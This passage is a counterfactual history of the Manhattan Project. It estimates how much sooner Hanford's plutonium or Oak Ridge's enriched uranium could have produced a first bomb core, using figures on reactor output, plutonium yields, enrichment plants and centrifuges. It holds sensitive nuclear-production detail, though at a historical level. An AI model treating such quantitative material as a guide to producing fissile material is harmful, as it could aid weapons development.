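| Packing, shipment and receipt at Los Alamos | 21 May to 30 May | 9 |

The table follows the last slugs Hanford needed to make up the 6.4 kilograms. Irradiation continued throughout the first three stages. Converting the plutonium to metal overlapped with the deliveries and probably finished about two weeks after the last one.

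The least certain date is 27 March. It depends on a second curve in the same graph, which probably shows the megawatt-days accumulated in the slugs that operators had discharged, and therefore when the plutonium left the reactors. The Manhattan District is known to have plotted this quantity. Multiplying it by 0.91 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day gives a result within 3 per cent of the plutonium that Hanford had separated two months later, for five of the six months from April to September 1945. Wellerstein tentatively takes the curve to show tons of irradiated uranium processed, but Hanford would then have got about 800 grams of plutonium from each ton by the end of 1946, when Los Alamos was refusing plutonium from metal that held more than 200 grams a ton. The curve is hard to read at the low values around 27 March, so the date could be wrong by a couple of weeks in either direction.

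### Xenon poisoning

The first delay came within hours. At 1.40 a.m. on 27 September, the operators raised B Reactor to nine megawatts, less than 4 per cent of its rated power. The power then began to fall, and by the evening the chain reaction had stopped.

In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room*, Crawford Greenewalt, a DuPont manager who worked closely with the Chicago physicists, recalls plotting the decline that night and recognising a radioactive decay. He left the notes at the reactor and went to bed at two or three in the morning. By the time he got up, the physicist John Wheeler had worked out that radioactive iodine was turning into xenon, which was absorbing the reactor's neutrons.

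When uranium nuclei split, some of the fragments become iodine-135. This iodine decays into xenon-135 with a half-life of about seven hours, and the xenon decays with a half-life of a little over nine. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons about 70 times more strongly than any substance known before it. A reactor that has just started contains none, but xenon builds up over some hours of running, absorbing more and more of the neutrons that the chain reaction needs. After the reaction stops, the remaining iodine keeps producing xenon for a while, so the operators must wait for the xenon to decay before they can restart. Running at higher power produces more xenon, so the reactor needs a larger surplus of neutrons to keep going.

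The operators solved the problem by adding more uranium fuel in steps. B Reactor had started with fuel in only 901 of its channels, the aluminium tubes that ran through the graphite. By the end of October, it had reached the following power levels.

| Channels loaded | Power reached (megawatts) | Share of rated power (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 901 | 2 to 3 | 1 |
| 1,003 | 17 | 7 |
| 1,128 | 30 | 12 |
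| 1,300 | 60 | 24 |
| 1,500 | 90 | 36 |

According to the Manhattan District, theoretical calculations had indicated that 1,500 channels would be enough. With xenon in the reactor, 1,500 channels gave little more than a third of the rated power. But DuPont had built 2,004, and from the early results the physicists predicted that using them all would give 216 megawatts. They predicted that the power would then rise as neutrons destroyed traces of boron in the reactor and some of the new plutonium began to fission. B Reactor reached 250 megawatts on 4 February 1945.

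The reactor also needed spare control rods, which slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons. At a fresh start or after a long shutdown, there is no xenon to absorb the surplus neutrons, so a fully loaded reactor can gain power dangerously fast. DuPont had installed nine rods, although calculations had shown a need for only about three. Without the spare rods, the operators could not have used the extra channels safely.

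Gosling calls the spare channels fortuitous and notes that some of the scientists had complained that DuPont was too cautious. The Manhattan District credits good judgement. Both views have some merit. The designers had realised early on that some fission product might absorb a great many neutrons, although they did not know which one or how strongly. Xenon absorbed enough neutrons to stop a production reactor, but too few to be noticed in the small reactors near Chicago and at Oak Ridge. If it had been a stronger absorber, those reactors would probably have revealed it in time.

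With only 1,500 channels, each reactor would have been limited to about 90 megawatts. The fuel load would have been a quarter smaller, so each tonne of uranium would have run at about half the planned power, and a slug would have needed about twice as long to reach a given plutonium content. The extra channels that DuPont had paid for in advance provided most of the benefit that foresight would have, so xenon caused a delay of weeks instead of making the design fail.

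### How much of the slow start foresight would have removed

B Reactor took 131 days to go from start-up to full power. D Reactor took 56 days, from 17 December to 11 February, and F Reactor took 11, from 25 February to 8 March. The three reactors were almost identical, so most of the difference came from learning.

Diagnosing the xenon problem took only a day or two of B Reactor's 131 days. The operators spent the rest of October adding fuel step by step and measuring the effect. For most of November they held the reactor at 90 megawatts to collect data before deciding how much more fuel to load. They left the last 500 or so channels empty until a test in December, in which they loaded D Reactor completely, without water, and checked that its safety rods could hold a full reactor. B Reactor was fully loaded on 28 December, but the operators still had to raise its power from about 150 megawatts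 to 250.

Nearly all of this was time spent finding out. But B Reactor was making plutonium in the meantime, so foresight would not have saved the whole difference between 131 days and 11. A rough estimate of its output up to 4 February, assuming an average of 30 megawatts in October and 200 in the final climb, is

(35 × 30) + (50 × 90) + (38 × 200) ≈ 13,000 megawatt-days.

The sum leaves out eight days in late December when operators stopped the reactor to load the remaining channels. At full power, B Reactor would have produced the same amount in about 52 days, so it lost about 79 days' output. A start like F Reactor's would have lost about five days' output, so the saving is roughly 74 days, or a little over ten weeks.

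This assumes that the operators believed the adviser. They could have checked a prediction about xenon within a day of start-up, but if they distrusted the adviser, they would still have wanted to test the safety rods and raise the power gradually. If the adviser gave only answers, the project might have saved a week or two.

### Why the first core took longer than a month

Full power still did not mean a core. D Reactor reached it on 11 February, a week after B Reactor. By 27 March the two had been at full power together for 44 days. If they ran without long stops, they made

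44 × 500 × 0.91 ≈ 20,000 grams

of plutonium in that time, enough for three cores. Yet only about one core's worth had left any of the reactors by then.

The difficulty was that the plutonium was spread through a full load of about 250 tonnes of uranium. At 250 megawatts, each tonne averaged one megawatt and gained 0.91 grams of plutonium a day. After a month, the reactor held enough plutonium for a core, but only about 27 grams per tonne. To recover it all, the operators would have had to empty the reactor and put the entire load through the separation plant.

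On 28 November 1944, the operators discharged the first slugs, 7.5 tonnes containing, by calculation, 196 grams of plutonium, or 26 grams per tonne. A core made entirely from slugs like these would have required almost 240 tonnes. *The Taming of Plutonium* (Martz, Freibert and Clark, 2021) gives the maximum plutonium content of the irradiated uranium as 250 to 300 parts per million, or grams per tonne. At about 260 grams per tonne, a core requires 24 tonnes.

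Discharging slugs early therefore brings the first plutonium out sooner, but the separation plant must process more uranium for each gram. The next table gives rough estimates of this trade-off for Hanford. They assume that the operators took slugs from the middle of the reactor, where neutrons were most plentiful and plutonium built up at twice the average rate. They also assume that a separation plant processed one tonne of uranium a day, about its early pace, and lost no plutonium.

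| Days at full power | Plutonium (grams per tonne) | Slugs for one core (tonnes) | Days of separation, one plant | Days of separation, two plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76 | 81 | 81 | 41 |
| 60 | 109 | 57 | 57 | 28 |
| 120 | 218 | 28 | 28 | 14 |

With one separation plant, irradiation and separation together take 123 days if the uranium is discharged after six weeks, 117 days if it is discharged after 60 days, and 148 days on the third schedule. Discharging after six weeks is slower than waiting for 60 days because the extra separation time exceeds the time saved in the reactor. With two plants, the totals fall to 83, 88 and 134 days, and the six-week schedule becomes slightly faster than the 60-day one. The best schedule an adviser could have recommended therefore depended on how many separation plants were ready.

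These totals are rough. The Department of Energy's *B Reactor* gives a smaller fuel load, 200 tons, with which each slug would have gained plutonium about a third faster. Operators could also have discharged slugs in batches, so that the chemists worked on the first while the rest stayed in the reactor. But real plants lose some plutonium.

### Plutonium-240 and the length of irradiation

Slugs can also usefully stay in the reactor for only a limited time, because some of their plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Plutonium-240 nuclei sometimes split on their own, releasing neutrons. In a bomb, these neutrons can start the chain reaction before the core is fully assembled, which wastes most of the explosion. This problem ruled out the gun method for plutonium in July 1944.

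Plutonium-240 forms from plutonium-239, so its share of the total grows as irradiation continues. Doubling the exposure roughly doubles both the amount of plutonium and the percentage of it that is plutonium-240. In August 1946 Los Alamos stopped accepting plutonium from metal irradiated to more than 200 grams per tonne, and Hanford had to change its discharge schedule. This limit would have mattered little for the first core, because anyone in a hurry would have discharged the slugs before reaching it.

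Published irradiation times for Hanford range from six weeks to 120 days. Hayes (2017), in *Applications of Nuclear Physics*, gives about six weeks for B Reactor but also explains that no single figure can be right, because what matters is the total number of neutrons that pass through the uranium. A slug at the edge of the reactor needs longer than one in the middle, and any slug needs nearly three times as long at 90 megawatts as at 250. Hanford also planned its discharges so that the first slugs to reach the separation plants contained little plutonium and later ones progressively more. Six weeks is believable for an early discharge low in plutonium, but not for slugs with 250 grams per tonne, which would have needed more than four months at full power even at twice the average rate.

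### Cooling and separation

Hanford normally let discharged slugs cool for 35 days, but in December 1945 it extended this to 60 days after finding radioactive iodine on sagebrush many miles from the plant. The main isotope responsible, iodine-131, loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so about 5 per cent was left after 35 days and about half a per cent after 60. The wartime cooling time was already a compromise between speed and safety. An adviser could have told the project exactly how much iodine a shorter wait would release, but could not have made the iodine decay faster.

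The first slugs cooled for only about four weeks. Gosling dates their discharge to Christmas Day 1944, but the Manhattan District's date of 28 November fits the later events much better. Chemists began dissolving the slugs in the last week of December, so a Christmas Day discharge would have left no time for the several weeks of storage that Gosling also reports. The plant's final stage received concentrated plutonium on 16 January, and DuPont handed the first finished batch to the Army on 2 February.

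That first batch took over five weeks to separate, compared with about 20 days for the material that completed the first core. Inexperience probably explains much of the difference. By February the plant was recovering 74 per cent of the plutonium. Chemists had measured a loss of about 13 per cent and attributed the rest to inaccurate sampling and to plutonium held up in the equipment. Foresight might have reduced the measured loss, but some of the first plutonium would still have stayed in the pipes and tanks. If a core required 6.2 kilograms of separated plutonium, the slugs had to contain 8.4 kilograms at 74 per cent recovery, or 7.1 kilograms at 87 per cent. One reactor could produce the extra 1.3 kilograms in less than six days.

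The operators had also spent the autumn practising. They ran water through the equipment, then chemicals, then uranium that had never been in a reactor, and finally uranium with a trace of radioactivity. These trials did not delay the first plutonium, because they took place while the slugs were still in the reactor or cooling. If B Reactor had reached full power in October, the operators would have had less time for them.

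### Shipment and conversion to metal

Hanford sent its available plutonium to New Mexico by truck once a week, and the drive took 36 hours. Wellerstein finds that plutonium reached Los Alamos about ten days after Hanford produced it, so most of the delay came from waiting for the next convoy and from handling at each end. Sending a special truck for the last part of the first core would have required no knowledge of physics and could have saved perhaps a week.

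At Los Alamos, chemists purified the plutonium again and turned it into metal. Martz and colleagues report that the chemists made 3.33 kilograms of metal in May 1945. The laboratory had received only 3.1 kilograms of plutonium by 16 May, so the chemists can hardly have been more than two weeks behind the deliveries.

They could work at this pace because they had already solved the hard problems on tiny samples. Plutonium has several crystal forms, which differ greatly in density. In late 1943 and early 1944, measurements of its density ranged from 13 to over 22 grams per cubic centimetre, and nobody understood why. In March 1944 the metallurgists made the first piece large enough to see without magnification, which weighed 20 milligrams. By early 1945 they had identified five of the forms, and they then found an alloy that kept its shape.

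An adviser could have explained all this in an afternoon. On the actual timetable, the explanation would have spared the metallurgists much puzzlement but would not have produced the first core any sooner, because they found the answers before kilograms of plutonium arrived. If Hanford had delivered its plutonium six months earlier, however, they would have needed those answers sooner, along with practice in applying them.

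### Attempts to hurry the first plutonium

By July 1944 the project's planners had largely finished studying a programme to produce two kilograms of plutonium as quickly as possible. They dropped it in August and went back to maximising output over a longer period. Two kilograms was about a third of what a core turned out to need, and without the gun method, nobody had a workable design for a plutonium bomb. An adviser who knew the size of the core and how to detonate it would have given the planners a reason to revive the programme.

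By early 1945 plutonium deliveries had become predictable. Groves's biographer says in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Robert S. Norris Interview* that Groves could now begin to see roughly when there would be enough plutonium for a test and for a bomb. The remaining question was whether Hanford could deliver sooner.

Hanford's output rose sharply that spring, from less than a kilogram in April to nearly seven in May. If the second curve in Wellerstein's graph shows megawatt-days, the slugs discharged in April contained 3.6 times as much plutonium as those discharged in March. A second separation plant began work on 10 April. On 20 April, as the river warmed, operators at D and F Reactors began chilling part of the cooling water.

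On 9 April DuPont also proposed running D Reactor above its rated power. D Reactor reached 280 megawatts, 12 per cent above its rating, on 9 June, and F Reactor reached the same level on 11 August. The extra power came too late to help with the first bombs. Even a slug that left D Reactor on 9 June would have needed about two months for cooling, separation and shipment, and the attack on Nagasaki took place on 9 August. The second separation plant was far more useful, because it could start at once on slugs that had already cooled.

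### The shortest time from start-up to core

If the project's leaders had believed the answers, the operators could have loaded all 2,004 channels at the outset and brought B Reactor to full power as quickly as they later did with F Reactor. The remaining time to a plutonium core would have depended mainly on how many separation plants were ready and how much risk the leaders would accept.

| Stage | Fast case (days) | Slower case (days) |
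|---|---|---|
| Reaching full power | 11 | 11 |
| Irradiation at full power | 42 | 60 |
| Cooling | 28 | 35 |
| Separation | 41 | 57 |
| Shipment | 3 | 9 |
| Conversion to metal | 7 | 14 |
| Total | 132 | 186 |

The fast case assumes two separation plants working from the start, a cooling time as short as the first batch's, and a truck that leaves without waiting for the weekly convoy. The slower case assumes one separation plant and the usual wartime practice. The shortest time from start-up to a core's worth of metal was therefore about four and a half months in the fast case and six in the slower one. The actual time was about 260 days, or eight and a half months, counting two weeks for conversion after 30 May. Foresight would have saved between 74 and 128 days.

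Extra reactors would not have shortened this stage much. They would have made more plutonium overall, but each slug would have taken just as long to build up its plutonium. One reactor was enough for the first core, and the other two mattered mainly for later cores. If the only goal had been the earliest possible bomb, the workers and materials that went into D and F Reactors would have been better used to finish B Reactor and a second separation plant.

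## Whether enriched uranium could have come sooner

By 17 July 1945, the day after the Trinity test, Oak Ridge had shipped 64 kilograms of enriched uranium to Los Alamos, enough for one bomb. The gun method needed no test, so the date of a uranium bomb depended mainly on when the material arrived. If foresight could have sped up Oak Ridge enough, the first bomb would have used uranium.

### The three enrichment plants

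Oak Ridge enriched uranium in three ways. In the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, machines gave uranium atoms an electric charge and sent them through a magnetic field, which bent the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply. The machines stood in large ovals called racetracks. Alpha racetracks did the first stage of enrichment and Beta racetracks did the second. In the gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, pumps drove a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, each of which let slightly more of the lighter molecules through. In the thermal diffusion plant, S-50, the lighter isotope in a liquid tended to drift towards a hot surface and away from a cold one.

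| Plant | Building work began | First operation | Fully running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 | February 1943 | November 1943, but with faults; January 1944 | October 1944 (Alpha racetracks) |
| K-25 | October 1943 (main building) | January 1945 | August 1945 |
| S-50 | July 1944 | September 1944 | March 1945 |

During the war, only Y-12 could enrich uranium to the level a bomb needed, so all the uranium for the bomb passed through it. But Y-12 enriched natural uranium slowly, because its machines could handle only a limited number of atoms a day and nearly all of them were the wrong isotope. Doubling the share of uranium-235 in the feed would roughly double the output. K-25 and S-50 eventually supplied richer feed, but very little of it before the spring of 1945.

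### When the uranium reached Los Alamos

Wellerstein worked out the shipments from a graph and figures in a top secret appendix to the Army's history of the project. The last column compares the running total with the 64 kilograms in the Hiroshima bomb.

| Date | Total shipped (kg) | Average since previous date (grams a day) | Share of one core (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 1944 | 2.6 | – | 4 |
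| 19 November 1944 | 5.4 | 65 | 8 |
| 4 March 1945 | 26.4 | 200 | 41 |
| 25 March 1945 | 31.9 | 262 | 50 |
| 22 April 1945 | 38.7 | 241 | 60 |
| 20 May 1945 | 44.6 | 212 | 70 |
| 17 July 1945 | 64.3 | 340 | 100 |
| 12 August 1945 | 80.8 | 632 | 126 |
| 9 September 1945 | 104.4 | 842 | 163 |
| 2 December 1945 | 204.9 | 1,197 | 319 |
| 30 December 1945 | 256.8 | 1,853 | 400 |

These weights include the uranium-238 that remained in the product. Popp and colleagues give a lower figure, about 70 kilograms by mid-August, probably because they count only the uranium-235.

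Oak Ridge would have needed nearly three years to produce a core at its October and November 1944 rate, but 35 days at its December 1945 rate. Most of that improvement came too late for the first bomb. Output fell slightly in April and May 1945, when Oak Ridge was rearranging the flow of uranium between its plants, and did not climb steeply until the summer.

An adviser could therefore have helped by raising Y-12's output during 1944 or by bringing forward the steep rise in output of mid-1945. The second would have helped more.

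### The early faults at Y-12

The first racetrack started up in November 1943 but soon failed because its magnets shorted out. In December Groves sent the magnets back to the factory for cleaning. The second racetrack was working by the end of January 1944, the first and third by March, and the fourth in April. The faults probably caused a delay of about three months.

Preventing them would have gained very little on its own. Y-12 had shipped a total of 2.6 kilograms by 7 October 1944. Three more months of such early operation could hardly have produced more than another 2.6 kilograms, an amount Y-12 produced in about eight days in the early summer of 1945.

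Lost uranium was a more serious problem. In early 1944 only one part in 5,825 of the uranium feed emerged as product, and much of the rest splattered over the equipment. By January 1945, after a great effort to recover the lost uranium, about 10 per cent of the uranium-235 in the feed was reaching the product. An adviser could have explained at the start where the uranium would go and how to recover it.

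To see how much this might have gained, suppose the plant had worked as well from the beginning as it did in the winter of 1944–45, when nine Alpha racetracks supported an output of about 200 grams a day. Four racetracks would then have supported about 89. With four of them running from the middle of April 1944 and all nine from 7 October, the total by 19 November would have been

(175 × 89) + (43 × 200) ≈ 24,200 grams,

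instead of 5,400. Starting the first four racetracks three months earlier would have added another 8 kilograms. Together these gains come to nearly 27 kilograms, so Oak Ridge would have completed the first core when it had actually shipped only about 37. That was in mid-April 1945, three months before the real date.

This estimate is generous, because part of the improvement came from practice. Tennessee Eastman, the company running Y-12, had trained operators who were mostly young women straight from high school. Kenneth Nichols, the Army's district engineer, found that they were outproducing Lawrence's scientists from Berkeley. Lawrence agreed to a race and lost. The scientists kept stopping to investigate small movements of the dials, while the operators kept the machines running. Foresight would have settled the scientists' questions, but the plant would still have needed time to train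 thousands of operators.

### The search for a diffusion barrier

K-25 had a more fundamental problem, which was that its builders started work before anyone had a barrier that was fine enough, strong enough and able to withstand a very corrosive gas. By August 1943 the whole plant was at risk of cancellation because it still lacked one. Groves chose a new type of barrier on 16 January 1944, although at first only 5 per cent of samples were good enough. By April two pilot plants had raised this to 45 per cent.

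The first section of K-25 was ready for test runs on 17 April 1944, but it had no barriers. According to Popp and colleagues, trouble making them delayed the first process gas until January 1945. If an adviser had named the right barrier at the end of 1942, when the Army hired a company to design the plant, manufacturers could have spent 1943 learning to make it. The first section might then have started nine months earlier.

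It is less clear that the whole plant would have been ready nine months earlier. In August 1943, before they knew what barrier they would use, the designers scheduled K-25 to reach an enrichment of 5 per cent by 1 June 1945. The plant met that target, and some of its product reached nearly 7 per cent in May. The designers may have allowed plenty of time to find a barrier, but it is also possible that constructing the building and making the pumps, tanks and pipes would have taken until 1945 anyway.

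The number of builders on the site might settle this, but the figures conflict. Popp and colleagues say the construction force peaked in April 1944, which would suggest that much of the building was done by the time the barriers arrived. The Manhattan District's count peaked in May 1945, at over 25,000 people on the site, although some of them were working on an extension. A fair range for the gain is zero to nine months.

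Having a barrier in hand would not necessarily have brought the first core forward, so the lower end of the range is no time saved. It would still have saved money and trouble, because Groves would not have needed to keep rival development teams at work or prepare to mass-produce a barrier that he later abandoned.

### Thermal diffusion as a first stage

Thermal diffusion is the clearest example of a useful method that the project overlooked. The physicist Philip Abelson developed it for the Navy, separately from the Army's programme. Groves visited the work within days of taking charge, before Abelson's pilot plant in Washington started in November 1942.

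Reviewers examined thermal diffusion in January 1943 and asked whether it could produce bomb material by itself. They estimated that a plant would take 18 months to build and another 600 days to reach steady production, so it could deliver nothing before 1946. That was a sound reason to reject it for the whole enrichment process. One of the reviewers, Eger Murphree, suggested using it only for the lower stages, in place of part of the gaseous diffusion plant, but the committee decided against this.

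In the spring of 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, heard about the Navy's work and saw that even slightly enriched uranium would be useful as feed for Y-12. He wrote to Groves on 28 April that using it could raise Y-12's output by 30 or 40 per cent. Groves approved the S-50 plant on 24 June. Builders broke ground on 9 July, and the first section started up 69 days later, on 16 September. Leaks then limited production. In October the whole plant produced less than 5 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium compound, compared with about 5,800 kilograms in June 1945.

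The S-50 thermal diffusion plant brought the Hiroshima bomb forward by about a week, according to a postwar estimate. In his memoirs, Groves regretted not having "appreciated the possibilities of thermal diffusion" sooner. He thought that he would otherwise have built a bigger and better plant, and that its effect on output in June and July 1945 "would have been appreciable."

The shipment figures allow a rough estimate of what "appreciable" meant. S-50 raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.71 per cent to about 0.86, so each kilogram of feed contained a fifth more of it. If Y-12 had received such feed from the start and its output had risen by a fifth, Oak Ridge would have completed the first core around the middle of June 1945, a month early. If output had risen by Oppenheimer's 30 to 40 per cent, the date would have been between late May and early June, but the committee that checked his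 figures thought them optimistic. Both estimates also slightly overstate the gain, because Y-12 did begin to receive some enriched feed in February 1945.

S-50 could have been approved as late as July 1943, because it took about nine months from approval to full operation and the first four Y-12 racetracks were not all running until April 1944. Steam was a tighter limit, because S-50 took its steam from K-25's power station, where the first boiler started only on 7 April 1944. An earlier plant would have needed its own boilers, or priority over other users of K-25's.

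### Linking the plants

Ord writes that the Americans realised only very late in the war that each process worked best at a different level of enrichment and that they could chain the processes together. This is true of thermal diffusion, but in August 1943, almost two years before the first core, Groves had already told the committee overseeing the project that K-25 would probably have to make partly enriched uranium for Y-12 to finish enriching. The link was already in the project's plans, but K-25 was not yet working.

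In September 1944 Nichols set up a committee to decide how to combine the plants, and its staff compared arrangements with mechanical calculators. By the spring of 1945 uranium was passing from S-50 to K-25 and then to Y-12. An adviser could have supplied the best arrangement at once, but that would have helped little before K-25 was running.

The table shows how much time each improvement might have saved. The last row assumes that the steep rise in output after 20 May 1945 depended on K-25, and would have begun on 20 August 1944 if K-25 had been nine months ahead of its actual schedule.

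| Improvement | First 64 kilograms shipped | Months gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 July 1945 | 0 |
| Y-12's first racetracks start three months earlier, with the same early losses | 9 July 1945 | ¼ |
| The same, with the early losses avoided | Mid-April 1945 | 3 |
| Thermal diffusion in time for Y-12, but nothing else | Late May to mid-June 1945 | 1 to 2 |
| Y-12 improved, and thermal diffusion in time | Early March 1945 | 4½ |
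| All of these, and K-25 nine months earlier | Mid-November 1944 | 8 |

The last date is the least reliable. Y-12 did not have all its Alpha racetracks until October 1944, so it could not have made full use of richer feed in August. Better operation of Y-12 probably also accounts for some of the rise in the summer of 1945. With foresight, the project could have had a uranium core from the existing plants between about mid-November 1944 and early March 1945.

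### The centrifuge dispute

Edward Teller's complaint, mentioned in the opening section, was about a fourth method, the centrifuge, which spins a gas very fast so that the heavier molecules collect towards the outside. The novelist Gregory Benford, who reports Teller's opinion, says in the Scientific American interview that another six months' work would have solved the engineering problems "without question" and led to a bomb by the spring of 1944. Benford is not neutral, since his father-in-law, Karl Cohen, did the calculations for the wartime centrifuge and is the hero of his novel.

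In 1941, the centrifuge received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, according to Wellerstein's *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012). Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, led most of the work. The electrical company Westinghouse built a model, but its parts kept failing because of severe vibration. Gosling calls the centrifuge "the big loser" of November 1942, when the project's leaders chose among the methods. Officials doubted that it could produce enough uranium in time, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Jesse Beams*.

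But the research continued for about another year, and its results were better than its reputation suggests. Reed reports in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project* that by early 1944 the engineers had built a full-sized prototype and tested it at close to production speed. Their pilot units had enriched uranium almost as much as theory predicted, and they had plans for production plants.

This counts against Teller in one respect, because the centrifuge got rather more than the six months he wanted and was still a prototype. He could reply that the work was slower than it might have been because the centrifuge had lost its place in the main programme. Even so, the results of early 1944 suggest that finishing a bomb by that spring would have required a better centrifuge as well as more patience.

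An adviser might have been able to supply a working centrifuge design. Wellerstein summarises research by Scott Kemp, a nuclear policy scholar then at Princeton, who argues that the wartime design was flawed but repairable. After the war, Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist held prisoner in the Soviet Union, and a few others got centrifuges to work. They used no special materials, and their engineering solutions all predated the Manhattan Project, most of them dating from around 1900. Ord draws the same conclusion from Kemp's work. The wartime teams had settled on a basic design too soon and then made only small changes to it.

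Popp and colleagues instead attribute the centrifuge's later success to a years-long materials programme within a decades-long British, Dutch and German collaboration. They conclude that the time available during the war was only a fraction of what a similar breakthrough would have required. However, they are writing about Germany, where bombing and shortages hampered the work, and they do not discuss Benford's claim. They also quote Beams, who studied the German centrifuges after the war and judged them far behind the American ones of late 1943.

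The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. Popp and colleagues explain how centrifuges became the most economical way to enrich uranium, but the Manhattan Project did not need an economical method. It had just built Y-12, which Ord describes as its most expensive method per unit of enrichment. Better materials let each later centrifuge do more work, but a poorer machine could still have been good enough if factories could make plenty of them. Materials therefore explain much of the gap between a wartime centrifuge and a modern one, but much less of the gap between Beams's prototype and a machine that ran reliably.

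I think Kemp has the better of the argument about a single machine.

Reed's pilot units had already confirmed the theory. The failures Gosling describes were mechanical, and Zippe's group later overcame failures of that kind with methods available in 1942. Beams mainly lacked knowledge that an adviser could have supplied.

A production plant would have needed thousands of these machines, all running for months with few breakdowns. Kemp's argument is weaker here, because a working laboratory design still needs a factory that can copy it. American industry was good at this sort of job. Chrysler turned over a whole Detroit factory to making large nickel-plated tanks for K-25, and had made more than 3,500 by the end of the war. Two companies made over 2,000 columns for S-50, to very fine tolerances, in about six months. But neither the tanks nor the columns had to spin, and even with perfect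 drawings, manufacturers would have needed time to set up machine tools, train workers and find out why some early machines broke.

The project's own record allows a rough timetable for a centrifuge plant, starting on 1 September 1942 with a correct design that everybody believed.

| Stage | Fast case (months) | Slower case (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Building and proving the first machines | 6 | 12 |
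| Making the rest and installing them | 12 | 19 |
| Enriching 64 kilograms | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 34 |

The first row is a guess, guided by Zippe's visit to the University of Virginia in 1958 and 1959, when he showed Beams's colleagues how to build his centrifuge. The second row uses K-25's schedule, which took 12 months from Groves's choice of barrier to the first gas and 19 months to the last stage. The third row assumes a plant about as productive as Oak Ridge was in the second half of 1945.

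The core would be ready in May 1944 in the fast case, close to Teller's date, and in July 1945 in the slower one, which is no improvement. Teller's claim is therefore barely believable for people who had the right design in 1942 and no serious trouble manufacturing it, and much less believable for the people actually on the project, with the design they had.

The centrifuge would also have been one of the easier answers to prove, because a single working machine fits in a laboratory. An adviser who arrived in January 1942 could have made good use of the eight months before September, because Beams already had a laboratory and money and could have tested a better machine without a site, an Army district or tons of pure uranium metal.

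### Uranium or plutonium

With foresight about xenon, irradiation and separation, Hanford could have had enough plutonium metal for a core 132 to 186 days after B Reactor started. The reactor actually started on 26 September 1944, so the metal could have been ready between early February and the end of March 1945. The improved Oak Ridge plants, with a range of mid-November to early March, would probably have produced enough uranium sooner.

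But Hanford also had more to gain than Oak Ridge from earlier decisions. Its builders could have arrived up to five months sooner. If the reactor had then been ready the full five months sooner, and the adviser had also worked out how to seal the slugs, the plutonium would have been ready between early September and late October 1944. At Oak Ridge, the Army took over its first land on 20 November 1942 and work on Y-12 began in February 1943, so the builders could have started at most about three months earlier. Running four racetracks on slightly enriched feed for three more months would have yielded less than 10 kilograms. That would have moved the uranium dates to between early November 1944 and late January 1945.

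Plutonium therefore gives the earlier date, but only by days in the closest case. If Hanford had gained two months instead of five, the two routes would have finished at about the same time. Giving one route priority would have widened the gap. A first plutonium core needed one reactor and one or two separation plants, whereas the best uranium date depends on three enrichment plants all running well ahead of schedule. The uranium route also cost about three times as much. A bomb that needed much less than 64 kilograms of uranium would narrow the gap.

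The centrifuge route could have been ready four months or more before plutonium, or most of a year after it. An adviser who knew for certain that wartime factories could make reliable centrifuges in quantity might well have chosen them. Nobody tried, so we can't be certain from the historical evidence that the factories could have done it, and plutonium is the better basis for estimating the earliest date.

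## Bomb design and the amount of material needed

The dates given so far assume that the rest of the bomb was ready by the time its core was. Los Alamos made the bomb, and most of the work there was finding out how to make one. *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the laboratory's official history, notes that when work began in April 1943 there was still a very small chance that the basic physics would rule out an efficient explosion.

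An adviser could have saved more labour at Los Alamos than in any other part of the project. In *The Manhattan Project Nuclear Science and Technology Development at Los Alamos*, Chadwick describes how physicists took apart four university accelerators and rebuilt them in New Mexico to measure the quantities that determine how much material a bomb needs. Their results were close to today's values, which an adviser could have written on a sheet of paper. From August 1944, five groups each developed a different way of observing a test implosion. One group abandoned its main scheme in March 1945, having achieved little with it.

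All this saved labour would have brought the first bomb forward only if the material had been waiting for the design.

### The 1944 crisis

Los Alamos at first planned to use the gun method for both uranium and plutonium. According to the Department of Energy, the head of ordnance gave implosion a low priority, and the physicist Seth Neddermeyer's tests of it drew relatively little attention. Late in 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that a fast, symmetrical implosion would need less material and could make bombs available sooner. Oppenheimer put the chemist George Kistiakowsky to work on implosion, but the gun remained the main plan.

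The laboratory received its first reactor-made plutonium, from X-10, in April 1944 (Morgan 2021, *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels*). Emilio Segrè's group found that it contained too much plutonium-240 for a gun-type bomb, and the laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun on 17 July. Three days later, Oppenheimer ordered that "all possible priority should be given to the implosion program", without neglecting the uranium gun (Carr 2021, *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*). By 14 August he had set up two new divisions, one for the physics of the implosion bomb and one for its explosives.

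An adviser could have given the same warning in April 1943, fifteen months earlier. Implosion took almost a year from Oppenheimer's order to a usable bomb. If the laboratory had put the same effort into implosion from the start, it might have finished in the spring of 1944 with no other help. That estimate is optimistic, because one method of observing implosions needed radioactive material from a reactor, and X-10 started only in November 1943.

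The warning would also have been hard to prove. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had predicted that plutonium-240 would form in a reactor and might cause trouble, but the laboratory abandoned the gun only after measuring reactor-made plutonium. In the answers-only version, the adviser, like Seaborg, could have predicted the problem but not proved it until April 1944. Before then, the adviser could have hoped for at most a few more people for Neddermeyer's implosion work.

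The crisis had little effect on the date of the first bomb. On 7 August 1944 Groves gave General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, a new timetable, with a uranium gun bomb due by 1 August 1945 and, if the experiments went well, small implosion bombs between April and June. The Trinity test took place sixteen days after the end of June. A plutonium gun would hardly have been quicker, because it would have needed more plutonium than implosion did, and Los Alamos did not have even 6.2 kilograms until 30 May.

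### Whether the bomb or its material was late

The designers froze the design of the uranium gun bomb in February 1945, according to Atomic Archive's *Freezing Weapon Design*. By the beginning of May everything except the uranium was ready. The laboratory finished the last uranium part on 24 July, a week after total uranium shipments had passed 64 kilograms. A perfect gun design in 1942 would only have lengthened the wait for uranium.

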